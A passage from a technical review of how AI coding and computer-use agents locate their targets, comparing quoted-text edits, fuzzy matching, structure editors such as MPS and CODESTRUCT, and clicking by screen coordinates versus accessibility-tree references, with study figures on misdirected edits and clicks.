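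Missing feedback can mislead an agent even when the file is undamaged. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an agent whose malformed edit command left the file unchanged without raising an error. When the tests kept failing, the agent attributed the failures to its reasoning and changed its approach, although it had never tried the original fix. In Althoubi's terms, this is neither a silent failure, because the file is undamaged, nor a clean one, because the agent received no error.

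In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making refusals rare. In their system, the main model describes a change in plain language, a smaller model writes the edit, and another small model reads files and passes on only the relevant code. With GPT-5 as the main model, the share of edits without a formatting error rose from 93.4% to 96.9%, the share of issues solved rose from 69.9% to 72.0%, and the cost fell by 17.9%.

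Three other models had more room to improve, since 18% to 24% of their edits failed with ordinary string replacement. The new system cut this to 4–6%, but the models solved only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points more issues, in a test with 100 issues and two runs each. The small gain suggests that these agents usually recovered from a refused edit by trying again. That supports treating a clean failure as a minor problem, at least for recent models.

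But "edit success" here means only that the command had no formatting error, so a correctly formatted edit to the wrong place counts as a success. A plain-language instruction also leaves the smaller model to decide exactly what to change, which adds another chance for the edit to end up in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether that happens.

Company data show that refusals are similarly common. Sweep sells a coding agent for the JetBrains code editors, and its post *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that about 13% of the agent's string-replacement calls failed in production, while reading and searching failed less than 1% of the time. Sweep doesn't give the number of calls, and the post promotes its product.

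| Setting | String-replacement edits that failed |
|---|---|
| Sweep, production use | about 13%, later 8% |
| nwyin, three models | 15% (20 of 134) |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GLM-4.7 | 20.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K2 | 24.4% |

The table shows that agents still get errors on a noticeable share of quoted edits. Readers can't use it to rank the models, because the tasks and definitions differ.

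### Near misses or invented text

Developers disagree about why quotations fail, and whether fuzzy matching is worth its risk depends on the reason. It saves good edits if models mostly get a space or an indent wrong. But if models mostly quote text that doesn't exist, there is no correct match to find, and fuzzy matching may settle on a false one.

Bui attributes failed edits in OpenDev to search text that nearly matched the file. The first edit tool tried an exact match and then one that ignored surrounding whitespace, a design Bui calls the "single largest source" of errors about missing text. Recurring patterns in the failure logs included wrong indentation, altered escape sequences (codes for special characters) and code that the model had reconstructed from memory. OpenDev now tries nine matching methods, from strict to loose. Bui says this resolved "the vast majority" of edit failures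 but gives no counts.

nwyin found almost no near misses. A tolerant matcher was active during the string-replacement runs, with 114 successful edits and 20 failures, and it never once made a difference. About 11 of the failed quotations were invented text. About eight contained line numbers, which the model had copied from the display into the quotation. Only one had a whitespace error.

Both could be right about their own systems. nwyin's matcher tolerated only differences in leading and trailing spaces and in variant characters, so it could not make some of the repairs OpenDev's nine methods attempt, such as fixing altered escape sequences. nwyin's tasks were also short, with one attempt each, whereas an agent in a long session may be quoting code it read many steps earlier.

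Sweep's data fit a third explanation, in which the model quotes correctly but the file has changed. In 77% of the failed calls, the quoted text wasn't in the file. Sweep traced many of these failures to JetBrains editors, which by default delete spaces at the ends of lines when they save. Claude models often wrote such spaces and later quoted their own code with the spaces included. When Sweep started deleting the spaces from the model's output before inserting it, and from the model's record of what it had written, the failure rate fell from 13% to 8%. On these figures, over a third of the failures were whitespace mismatches caused by the editor, which Sweep fixed without loosening the match.

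The same kind of repair would work for copied line numbers. A resolver can recognise and strip them by a fixed rule, then require an exact match. Fuzzy matching becomes dangerous when the agent has invented the text, because the most similar passage in the file may have nothing to do with the intended change. Bui's methods resolved most failures in the sense that the edits went through, but some may have been applied in the wrong place. OpenDev rejects multiple matches and reports new code errors to the agent after an edit. However, some of its methods accept similarity scores as low as 0.3, compared with 0.90 in Robust-Apply, though the two may compute the score differently.

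Widely used agents differ in how loose a match they accept. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 agents, Gemini CLI tries an exact match, then increasingly loose ones, and finally asks a language model to repair the failed edit. Pi normalizes details such as curly quotation marks and trailing spaces but never accepts text that is merely similar. Pi's approach is safer by Althoubi's numbers and, judging by nwyin's, appears to reject few good edits. None of these reports tests this directly by applying each fuzzy matcher to a large set of failed quotations from long sessions and counting how many edits reach the intended place.

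### When users edit the same code

Drift is common enough to matter if people keep working on a project while an agent edits it. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found changes by the user in 59.0% of them. The figure doesn't show how many of those changes happened between the agent reading a passage and editing it, but it suggests that drift is a problem outside the laboratory too.

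The researchers then tested nine models on 200 software issues while a simulated user interfered. Another model prepared small, plausible changes that conflicted with the task, averaging seven lines. They kept a change only if it didn't solve the issue and the known correct fix no longer worked when applied on top of it. When the agent reached the relevant code, the harness inserted the change and sent the agent a message about it from the "user", up to three times per run.

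The models' average solve rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. As a control, seven of the models also worked with user changes that did not conflict with the task, and their average fell by only 0.1 points, so interruption and drift did little harm by themselves. The models had difficulty noticing that the new code was wrong and dealing with it. Among runs that failed on issues the model had previously solved, 63.3% ended with the conflicting code still in place.

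The agents worked through a shell, so the experiment can't show whether quotations or line tags would have helped. Either method would catch a change to the lines the agent was about to replace, but not a conflicting change a few lines away. A whole-file tag or OpenDev's time check would catch both kinds of change and make the agent read the file again.

Even then, the agent has to recognise the conflict. When Tan and colleagues inserted the changes without any message, four models lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. Adding the message helped one of them and slightly hurt the other three.

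## Editing named parts of a program: structure editors for people and for agents

Editing by line number, quotation or line tag treats a program as text. But a program also has a grammatical structure, in which files contain functions, functions contain statements, and statements contain expressions. An abstract syntax tree (AST) represents a program as a tree of these parts, and a structure editor lets its user change the tree directly. Some researchers call it a projectional editor, because the text on the screen is only a view, or projection, of the tree.

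Researchers have been building structure editors for people for over forty years, and have recently started building them for agents. The studies with people matter here because they counted both the mistakes a structure editor prevents and the ones it introduces, which nobody has yet done for agents.

### Templates that nobody can mistype

Teitelbaum and Reps (1981), in *The Cornell Program Synthesizer*, described an editor that about 1,500 beginners a year used at Cornell University. To write a conditional statement, a student types a short command and the editor inserts a template:

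```
IF ( condition )
   THEN statement
   ELSE statement
```

The words `condition` and `statement` are placeholders. The student fills each one with another template or with a short typed phrase such as `k > 0`. The editor rejects a template that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. The cursor cannot enter the keywords or punctuation, so a student can't misspell THEN or delete a bracket. Typed phrases can still contain errors, so the editor checks each one as soon as the cursor leaves it and reports mistakes such as a missing quotation mark.

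Working on the tree also changes what counts as a single edit. To put an existing IF statement inside a loop, a student using a line editor makes one edit above the statement and another below it, and the program is broken between the two edits. In the Synthesizer, the loop's opening and closing lines belong to one template. The student cuts the IF statement, inserts the loop and puts the statement back inside it. This takes seven keystrokes, and the program never contains half a loop.

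Teitelbaum and Reps originally wanted their editor to prevent every error at every stage, but had to give that up. To change a variable's type, a student had to delete its declaration and insert a new one, and in the meantime every phrase that used the variable was wrong. The editor therefore tolerates such phrases and highlights them until the student corrects them. It does guarantee that the templates nest properly.

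### Programs with holes

*Hazelnut* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2016) extended the guarantee from grammar to types. An expression's type is the kind of value it produces, such as a number or text, and many languages reject a program that uses one type where it needs another. Hazelnut is a calculus, a language small enough for mathematical proofs, and it includes the editing commands as well as the programs.

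Programs in Hazelnut can contain holes for missing parts. An unfinished sum like `3 + □` is a meaningful program of type "number", although its value can't be computed yet. If the user enters an expression of the wrong type, the editor keeps it but wraps it in a hole, so the rest of the program still has definite types.

The main theorem is that if the types in a program make sense before an edit, they still make sense after it, whichever editing command the user chooses. An editor could achieve this trivially by forbidding nearly every edit, but the researchers also proved that users can reach any well-typed program through some sequence of commands. They checked their proofs with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

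These theorems cover programs and commands but not the user's intention, so a proof can rule out entire classes of error without changing how likely misdirected actions are. If an agent is supposed to raise the production system's `keep_days` from 30 to 90 in the settings file but raises the staging value instead, the file is well-typed both before and after the edit.

### Which errors vanish and which appear

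Strict structure restricts programmers less than it might seem to, because they rarely use the full freedom of text. Ko, Aung and Myers (2005), in *Design requirements for more flexible structured editors*, studied how Java programmers edit and found that a small set of patterns accounted for every edit. About two-thirds of the edits changed names or lists. Most edits preserved the program's structure, except that a bracket or other delimiter was sometimes missing for a moment, which a strict structure editor doesn't allow.

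In *Efficiency of Projectional Editing*, Berger, Völter and colleagues studied MPS, a structure editor from JetBrains. They had earlier surveyed 21 industrial developers who used such editors. The developers mostly had no trouble with basic editing, though some deleted more than they meant to. They disliked editing expressions such as `a+b*(c+f)` and wanted more freedom than an editor allows when it keeps the program's tree valid at all times.

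For the experiment, the researchers randomly divided 14 graduate students into a group of eight, who used MPS after a 45-minute tutorial, and a group of six, who used Eclipse, a conventional text-based editor. Three weeks later, five professionals who regularly worked with MPS did the same tasks. The average times in seconds were:

| Task | Students, MPS | Students, text | Professionals, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
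| Correct logical expressions | 322 | 162 | 162 |
| Enter a given sorting algorithm | 228 | 224 | 142 |
| Write function signatures | 438 | 430 | 142 |
| Restructure existing code | 1,700 | 1,567 | 887 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that a short tutorial was enough to make students about as fast in MPS as in a text editor. The averages support this for three of the tasks, but on expressions the MPS students took twice as long on average. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though a test with 14 people can easily miss a real one.

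The professionals were significantly faster than both groups of students on the last two tasks. Practice with MPS probably explains part of this, but the professionals had also been programming for five to ten years, compared with one or two for the students. Some students in the text group, for example, had to find out how to declare a data structure in C. No professionals did the tasks in a text editor, so the experiment doesn't show how much each kind of experience helped.

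The researchers also went through the screen recordings and counted errors. On the expressions task, the averages per person were:

| Error | Students, MPS | Students, text | Professionals, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing mistake | 3.75 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Insertion the editor marks as invalid | 2.62 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Valid insertion with the wrong result | 2.5 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| Deleting too much | 2.38 | 0 | 1.0 |

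MPS users made fewer typing mistakes but more errors of every other kind. The errors most like an agent's silent failures were valid insertions that produced the wrong result. One participant wanted to negate all of `p && q` ("p and q"). She typed an exclamation mark ("not"), and the editor attached it to `p` alone. After she added brackets, the expression read `(!p && q)`. This is valid code, but it doesn't mean what she intended, so the editor had no error to flag.

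Experience reduced these errors, but the professionals still averaged 1.6 each, about nine times as many as students using a text editor. The errors come mainly from changing existing expressions, where a seemingly small edit may require regrouping the tree. When people entered the sorting algorithm from scratch, MPS students averaged only 0.12 such errors and the professionals made none.

Participants also had trouble selecting the right part, because neighbours on the screen aren't always neighbours in the tree. In `1+2+3`, one participant wanted to select `1+2`, but with the cursor at the 2 the editor selected `2+3`. Another deleted something in a parameter list, but the cursor then jumped to an unexpected place and the next deletion removed the wrong thing. Participants often noticed and pressed undo. The feature behind these accidents also lets a user remove an if statement and everything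 inside it in one go.

MPS gives each node of the tree a permanent identifier, and every use of a variable points to the identifier of its declaration. Renaming a variable therefore updates all its uses. But students who cut code from one function and pasted it into another broke these links, and one student found that some variables pointed to the wrong objects. The professionals mostly used a dedicated move command, which preserves the links and skips places where the code would be invalid. Their advantage on restructuring tasks seems to have come from choosing commands that suit a tree.

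A larger experiment with beginners favoured the structure editor more clearly. In *Experimental Comparison of the Effectiveness and Error Rates*, Petro and Porubän (2024) had 83 first-year students write small programs that steer a robot around a map. Students using the structure editor MPS took an average of 16 minutes and 16 seconds on three of the tasks combined, while those using the text editor VS Code took 23 minutes and 6 seconds. The MPS group made no syntax errors, and the VS Code group averaged 3.15.

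The count of zero errors was nearly guaranteed, since MPS prevents syntax errors and the researchers didn't count logical ones. They also assigned editors to whole classes instead of individual students, and lost many of the recordings. Another task asked students to repair ten syntax errors, but the researchers had trouble setting it up in MPS, where some of the errors made whole functions disappear. Students complained that deleting with the cursor in the wrong place could remove more code than in a text editor. Only three said they would prefer to program in a structure editor, and three were undecided.

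### Editors that allow temporary disorder

More recent editors try to keep the tree while making it less rigid to edit. *tylr* (2022) attributes the difficulty of selecting code, which even experienced users report, to the fact that code adjacent on the screen may not form a unit in the tree. Its editor lets the user select and change code that cuts across units, and inserts holes so that the pieces can form a proper tree again.

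*Gradual Structure Editing with Obligations* (Moon, Blinn and Omar, 2023) developed this into an editor called teen tylr. The user can temporarily take a structure apart, and the editor generates "obligations", which stand for the pieces the user must still supply. For example, an opening bracket creates an obligation for the closing one. In a lab study with structurally complex tasks, participants did about as well with teen tylr as with a text editor on most tasks. Teen tylr also fixed most, but not all, of the usability problems the researchers had identified earlier. *Syntactic Completions with Material Obligations* (Moon, Blinn and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to ordinary malformed code, which its editor completes with obligations.

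A usable structure editor also takes a lot of work to build, and tool builders typically have to adjust its editing commands by hand. Beckmann, Rein and colleagues (*Structured Editing for All*, 2023) instead generated structure editors automatically from the grammars of existing text languages. These editors all share the same text-like way of editing. In their user study, people could edit code in complex general-purpose languages this way, as well as in small specialised ones.

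### CODESTRUCT, a structure editor for agents

Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, gave coding agents two commands that work on the syntax tree. The researchers work at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon. An agent using their tool names a function, class or method with a selector such as `file.py::ClassName::method`. The `readCode` command returns the complete function, or, for a large file with no selector, a list of the functions and classes in it. The `editCode` command makes changes in these steps:

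1. Parse the file into a tree, or reuse a tree stored from an earlier call.
2. Find the node that matches the selector. If there is none, return an error.
3. Indent the new code to fit its surroundings.
4. Insert the new code after the node, replace the node with it, or remove the node.
5. Check the result for syntax errors. If there are any, return an error and leave the file alone.
6. Write the file and report success.

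The agent's files remain ordinary text, unlike those in MPS, so the tree exists only while the tool is using it.

If the settings file had a tool like this, the agent could send "set `keep_days` in `production` to 90". This would change the right line however many lines a colleague had added at the top, and even though the staging section contains an identical line. The agent also wouldn't need to quote the existing text, so it couldn't misquote it.

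Yang and colleagues' line-number editor already had a syntax check, although Kim and colleagues present the check as something that distinguishes their tool from text-based editing. Misplaced edits that left the code valid still got through that editor. The search for the target in step 2 is the part that could prevent such misplacement.

### What the benchmark measured

The researchers tested six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects in which an agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. Each model worked once with text-based tools and once with CODESTRUCT:

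| Model | Solved, text | Solved, CODESTRUCT | Edit errors, text | Edit errors, CODESTRUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 426 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | 568 | 127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | 459 | 551 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | 458 | 109 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 6,556 | 5,155 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | 7,179 | 6,031 |

Edit errors fell by 76–88% for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder. Yet GPT-5 solved only six more issues out of 500, a difference that could easily disappear in a second run. This fits the earlier evidence from Zhang and colleagues that recent models usually recover from a refused edit. Costs also fell, by 19.5% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for GPT-5-mini.

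With text tools, 233 of GPT-5-nano's 500 runs ended in an empty patch, meaning that the agent stopped without producing a valid change. With CODESTRUCT, only 36 did, and the model solved 104 more issues. It also made 20% more edit errors. Kim and colleagues attribute this increase to the model finding the right code more often and continuing to try to edit it, where it would previously have given up. Qwen3-8B also produced fewer empty patches with CODESTRUCT, 138 instead of 179, but solved no more issues, presumably because it couldn't work out the right fix.

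Some of the benefit came from reading rather than editing. With `readCode` but not `editCode`, GPT-5-mini solved 60.6% of issues, 1.4 points fewer than with both, and the cost rose by 38.7%. With `editCode` but not `readCode`, it solved 56.8%, fewer than with text tools alone. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-32B and think that an agent that expects to navigate by name searches badly when it can't. If they are right, part of the drop without `readCode` comes from mismatched tools, and the comparison exaggerates how much structured reading helps.

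The gains were small on a second benchmark, CodeAssistBench, which has 135 programming-assistance tasks in seven languages. Four of the six models improved by 0.8 percentage points, or one task. Qwen3-32B gained the most, with 4.4 points, or six tasks.

These numbers don't measure whether edits reached the right place. Kim and colleagues counted errors by searching the agents' logs for failed replacements and failed calls to `editCode`, which are mostly clean failures. The count leaves out edits to the wrong function because they return "success". A more lenient resolver would also produce fewer errors, just as fuzzy matching eliminated refusals in Althoubi's test while sending some edits to the wrong place. A large fall in errors reduces cost and frustration, but the number of misdirected edits could have risen or fallen.

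It is unclear which text errors CODESTRUCT avoided. The paper motivates the tool with two familiar errors, a quotation that matches nothing and one that matches several places, but its appendix reports that neither error message appeared in the logs.

### When a name fits two functions

Kim and colleagues write that their selectors "unambiguously identify program entities". This is often true, but ordinary Python allows exceptions. Consider a file called `config.py` that chooses a backup folder for each operating system:

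```python
if sys.platform == "win32":
    def backup_dir():
        return "D:/backups"
else:
    def backup_dir():
        return "/var/backups"
```

Both functions have the path `config.py::backup_dir`, because the branches of an if statement have no names. Suppose an agent wants to move the Linux backups and sends a replacement for `backup_dir` that returns `/srv/backups`. If the resolver takes the first match, it replaces the Windows function. The result is valid Python, so the syntax check passes and the agent gets a success message. Linux machines keep using the old folder, and Windows machines get a Linux path. A test on Linux could show that the Linux folder hasn't changed, but it probably wouldn't show that the Windows path is now wrong.

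Such duplicates occur in ordinary code. In Python, the method that reads a property and the method that sets it normally share a name within one class. Java and C++ let programmers define several functions with the same name and different parameters. Duplicate names caused the 12.7% error rate for whole-function edits in Althoubi's test.

The published algorithm for `editCode` returns an error if no node matches, but it has no branch for two or more matches. A strict resolver would also return an error in that case, as Anthropic's sample tool does for quoted text. The error message could list the matching nodes with their line numbers or parameters so that the agent could choose one.

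Loose matching makes collisions more likely. With `readCode`, the selector `guf` can match `get_user_file`, and a plain `load` can match a method called `load` in any class. This is convenient for reading, because the tool can return every match and an extra function does little harm. But an edit needs exactly one target, and `guf` matches `get_user_folder` equally well. Kim and colleagues stress that the matching is deterministic, meaning that the same selector always gives the same result for the same file, but that result could be the wrong function every time. They don't specify whether `editCode` uses the same loose rules. Requiring the exact full name would be much safer for edits.

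Renames are a form of drift that affects names differently from line numbers and quotations. If a colleague renames `get_user_file` to `fetch_user_file`, an exact selector with the old name matches nothing, so the edit fails without changing any code. A loose selector may change the wrong function. Before the rename, `guf` matched both `get_user_file` and `get_user_folder`, so a resolver that requires a single match would have refused it. Afterwards it matches only `get_user_folder`, so the same resolver applies the edit there.

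A colleague can also reuse a name, for example by renaming `save` to `save_old` and writing a new `save`. An agent that read the old function before this change and then replaces `save` will overwrite the new one. In a structure editor that stores the tree, structures keep their identity across edits (Beckmann, Thiede and colleagues, 2026), so the two functions would have different identities. Ordinary source files have nowhere to store these identities, so an agent editing them has to rely on names.

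A unique and unchanged name lets an edit find its target after the surrounding text changes, but because the edit checks only the name, it can't detect changes inside the target. Suppose an agent reads a function, a colleague fixes a bug in it, and the agent then replaces the whole function with a version based on the old code. The name still matches, so the edit goes through and deletes the fix. An edit that had to quote the old function would have failed. Likewise, an agent that sets `production`'s `keep_days` to 90 in the settings file never learns that a colleague has just set it to 60 for a reason.

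Reusing a stored tree could cause another version of this problem. If the file has changed since the tool parsed it, writing the old tree back would delete those changes, wherever they are in the file. First comparing the file's current contents with the version the tool parsed would prevent that.

A reference that combined the function's full name with a short hash of its text, as the agent last read it, would cover most of these cases. The resolver would apply an edit only if exactly one function matched both. Changes elsewhere in the file wouldn't block the edit, but a change to the function itself would. The hash would also distinguish two functions with the same name but different bodies. The agent could still choose the wrong function. Kim and colleagues didn't test such a scheme.

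### From programmers to models

The guarantees about syntax and types apply fully to models, because they hold for an edit regardless of who makes it. The findings about speed barely apply, because a person may spend a minute hunting for the right key combination, while a model sends one finished command.

Cursor mistakes also depend on how people use an editor. MPS has to infer which node a person means from the cursor's position, while an agent using CODESTRUCT names the node. In both tools, though, a mistake can affect a larger unit of code. Someone who picks the wrong node in MPS may delete an entire if statement, and an agent that picks the wrong selector may replace an entire function, where a wrong line number might have damaged one line.

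The units also determine how much code the agent has to write. Ko and colleagues found that people mostly edit names and lists, which are much smaller than functions. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the agent replaces a method by sending a complete new version. This is reasonable for a large change, but for a one-word change in a long method it carries the same risk of accidental changes as rewriting a whole file, and the syntax check won't detect most of them. Quoting a few lines to replace would be safer in that case, if the quoted text is unique.

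Experience is harder to compare between people and models. Most of the professionals in Berger and colleagues' experiment had used structure editors for at least a year and had learned to think in terms of the tree. A model doesn't improve from one session to the next unless a developer trains it or gives it notes, and the code it was trained on was mostly plain text. Kim and colleagues interpret their results as showing a "capability threshold" above which models can use structured commands reliably, but their evidence is thin. The two smaller Qwen models made 10 to 12 edit errors per issue with CODESTRUCT, but they made 13 to 14 with text tools, so their trouble isn't specific to trees. Only GPT-5-nano made more errors with CODESTRUCT, and it also attempted more edits. Dividing errors by attempted edits would show whether structured commands are harder for small models.

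People made more edits that were valid but wrong when they used a structure editor. This is the most important finding for safety, but it has not been tested for agents. Berger and colleagues had to study more than 28 hours of screen recordings to count these errors. An agent's log already contains every command, so a researcher could sample successful `editCode` calls and check whether each one changed the function the agent intended to change.

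## Clicking by screen coordinates or by element reference

A coding agent can read the full text of a file, and a parser can turn that text into a tree. An agent that operates ordinary software through its windows often gets only a picture. The window has a structure of buttons, fields and menus, but the agent can use that structure only if the application exposes it. Otherwise the agent has to point at a place on the screen, which identifies the target by position, as a line number does.

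### From a screenshot to a click

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent loop in which the model receives a screenshot at each step. The model returns a short description of the intended action, such as clicking the browser's Back button, and a command, such as `left_click` with the coordinates `[10, 20]`. The harness converts that point to the screen's coordinates and sends a mouse event there, so whatever control lies under the point receives the click.

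The conversion matters because models and screens often use different scales:

screen x = predicted x × screen width ÷ width of the model's scale

Some models predict points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. If the screen is 1,920 pixels wide, a horizontal prediction of 500 means pixel 960, and a harness that treated the 500 as a pixel position would click 460 pixels too far left. The vertical coordinate works the same way. Even closely related models can use different scales. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer on the 0–1,000 scale, although the model they started from answers in pixels when used with its released prompt.

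Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) warn in *Tactile* that agents on Macs can also mix up screenshot pixels, the scaled pixels of high-density displays and the global coordinates of the whole desktop. On a high-density display, a screenshot can have two pixels for each unit that mouse commands use, so a button at (800, 600) in the screenshot is at (400, 300) for the mouse. Their tool layer converts all coordinates to one system before the model sees them. Scaling bugs are easier to fix than the model's own errors because they shift every click in a predictable way, so a developer can find them with a few test clicks.

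### How small errors add up

Suppose a square button is 24 pixels wide and the model aims at its centre. Suppose also that the horizontal and vertical errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The click lands on the button if both errors are smaller than 12 pixels:

P(hit) = P(|Z| < 12/σ)²

Here Z is a standard normal variable. If σ is 4 pixels, each error stays within bounds 99.73% of the time, so a single click hits the button 99.46% of the time. In a task that needs twenty such clicks, all twenty hit about 90% of the time, since 0.9946²⁰ ≈ 0.90. If σ is 8 pixels, a single click hits 75% of the time, but all twenty hit only about 0.3% of the time.

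This is only an illustration, and it allows no retries, whereas a real agent can click again if it sees that its click did nothing. But the example shows why a harness shouldn't shrink screenshots carelessly to save tokens. If the harness halves a screenshot's width and height and the model is still off by 4 pixels in the smaller image, the click is off by 8 pixels on the screen.

Enlarging parts of the screenshot can make clicks more accurate. ConClick includes a method that enlarges three parts of the screenshot, predicts a click in each and compares these with the original prediction. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, this raised the trained model's accuracy from 66.0% to 72.4%. Some of that gain probably came from choosing the right control more often rather than from aiming more precisely.

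### Where wrong clicks land

The calculation assumes that the model has picked the right button and only its aim is off, but more often the model seems to have picked the wrong one. In *ConClick*, Zhang and colleagues collected 161,640 predicted clicks from ten models on five datasets and used a detector to identify what each missed click landed on. Averaged over the models, about 74–88% of the misses in each dataset hit another interface element, compared with 23–39% expected from random clicks.

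They also drew a box around each target, three times its width and height. For every model and dataset, the most common error was clicking another element outside this box. For a 24-pixel button, the box ends 36 pixels from the centre, which is 4.5 standard deviations even when σ is 8 pixels. Random imprecision would almost never send a click that far, so finer aim alone wouldn't prevent most of these mistakes. The ten models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may err differently.

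Some wrong clicks happen because the model matches words without understanding what they label. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes a model that had to click the "First Name" text box and instead clicked the words "First Name" above it. *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* distinguishes confusion between similar elements from fabrication, in which the model gives plausible coordinates for a control that doesn't exist. A coordinate resolver can't catch a fabrication because the coordinates still match a point on the screen, whereas a request for the missing control by name would fail without clicking anything.

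Lee and colleagues point out that a second model checking the agent's actions may approve a sensible intention even though the coordinates are wrong. Their checker draws a marker at the proposed point and checks what is under it before the click goes through. It also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. Together, the two features raised the average success rate across three benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4% with Gemini-3-Flash and from 31.0% to 38.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

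*SafeGround* (2026) has the model predict the same click several times, and the system can withhold the click if the points are too scattered. This resembles Robust-Apply, which refuses a code edit when two passages match almost equally well. This check should work well when a model's guesses split between two buttons, but less well when the model is consistently wrong. When at least two models in the ConClick comparison missed the same target, several of them chose the same wrong element in 55–79% of cases. If one model's repeated guesses also agree on a wrong button, the click will appear reliable.

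### Naming the element instead

If the controls in a screenshot are marked with numbers, the model doesn't have to choose coordinates. It answers with a number, and the harness clicks the corresponding control. The model can still choose the wrong number, but it can't choose the right button and click just beside it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hybrid Computer Use* that an early agent for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, took its marks from accessibility data and converted the chosen number into coordinates.

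The accessibility tree lists an application's controls with their roles, names and states. Developers build it for screen readers and other assistive technology. An agent that reads the tree can send a control's identifier instead of screen coordinates, as with Playwright's snapshots. On a Mac, the harness can often trigger a button's "press" operation without moving the mouse, so the button's size doesn't matter.

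Web programmers also use locators, which describe an element by properties such as its role and name. If an agent uses Playwright to click the button named "Delete" and the page has two, Playwright returns an error reporting the ambiguity instead of clicking. The basic find command in Selenium, an older browser tool, returns the first match, so the agent can delete the wrong record. A tool that locates quoted text can likewise either require a unique match or take the first one.

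*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with both kinds of command on simulated hospital and insurance websites. An agent that sees only screenshots sends `click_coord(x, y)`, and one that sees the accessibility tree sends `click(id)`. Agents generally completed more tasks with the tree, but the two setups differ in what the agent sees as well as how it clicks. The test sites also have clean, stable identifiers, which the researchers say real portals don't typically expose.

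Tactile uses accessibility data first, then falls back on text recognised in the screenshot, and then on plain visual control. On a set of Mac tasks, it raised the Codex agent's success rate from 41.1% to 50.0%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the gain was larger in applications that expose good accessibility data, at 10.0 percentage points against 5.6 elsewhere. But both gains are about a fifth of the agent's starting success rate in each group, so the results don't clearly show that better accessibility data caused the larger gain.

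### How element references fail

An agent can't refer to a control that isn't in the accessibility tree. According to Wang and colleagues, custom-drawn content may have no accessible elements, and items in a long list may be absent until the user scrolls to them. Applications can also expose wrong or outdated information. In one recorded run in the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field, but the tree didn't include the new value. The agent confirmed the value with a screenshot, then used the tree again to press OK.

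Elements often share a name. A table of customers may have an "Edit" button in every row, and the agent can't tell them apart if its list of elements omits the row each button belongs to. Missing or misleading names also cause errors. If a developer has mistakenly copied the label "Save" onto a button that deletes a draft, an agent relying on the tree will press it to save the draft, while one looking at the screen might notice the picture of a bin.

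Identifiers can fail silently if the harness reuses them. Suppose it numbers the controls from the top each time it lists them, and a new button appears above the one the agent wants. The agent's old identifier now belongs to a neighbouring control, and the resolver accepts it because it exists. Line numbers have the same problem, though identifiers look more structured. A harness can avoid this by never reassigning an identifier to a different control.

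An action can fail even when the agent refers to the correct element. On Linux, the accessibility system can report that it invoked a button's action even if the application didn't do what the user wanted. An agent that relies on this report may carry on with a form that was never saved. Wang and colleagues' interface therefore lets the agent add a step that waits for a particular result, such as a checkbox becoming checked, and stops the remaining actions if the result doesn't appear.

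### What breaks when a website changes

People who write automated tests for websites dealt with these problems long before AI agents existed. A test script needs to find the same button after developers release a new version of the site. The earliest tools recorded screen coordinates. *PESTO* (Stocco, Leotta and colleagues, 2014) describes the resulting tests as fragile and dependent on a particular screen resolution and window position.

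Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2014), in *Visual vs. DOM-based Web Locators*, compared two newer methods. Visual locators store a small image of the element and search the screen for it. Page-structure locators find the element through the document object model (DOM), the browser's tree of the page's elements. They wrote equivalent tests for six web applications with each method, ran them on a later release of each application and counted the locators that needed repair.

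| Application | Visual locators broken | Page-structure locators broken |
|---|---|---|
| MantisBT | 15 of 127 | 29 of 106 |
| PPMA | 78 of 81 | 24 of 42 |
| Claroline | 56 of 158 | 30 of 126 |
| Address Book | 103 of 122 | 14 of 54 |
| MRBS | 56 of 83 | 29 of 51 |
| Collabtive | 4 of 135 | 36 of 108 |
| Total | 312 of 706 | 162 of 487 |

Leotta and colleagues report that 93% more visual locators broke than page-structure ones, partly because the visual tests needed more locators, for example one for a ticked checkbox and another for an unticked one. The share that broke was 44% for visual locators and 33% for page-structure ones.

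In Collabtive, the developers had removed an unused container from almost every page. The pages looked the same, so the images still matched. Most of the page-structure locators that broke were paths through the tree, of the form "the second container, then …", and the second container had become the first. Such paths made up 177 of the 487 page-structure locators in the study. A path that depends on counting elements is a positional reference, and like a line number, it can break when something before it is added or removed. Automatically numbered identifiers have the same weakness, since adding one link can renumber everything after it.

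These rates don't carry over to an agent that rereads the page before each click, but they apply more directly to one that saves a successful sequence of actions and replays it weeks later. The count also doesn't separate broken locators that found nothing from those that found the wrong element. A tester has to repair both, but the second kind can make an agent act on the wrong element instead of just failing.

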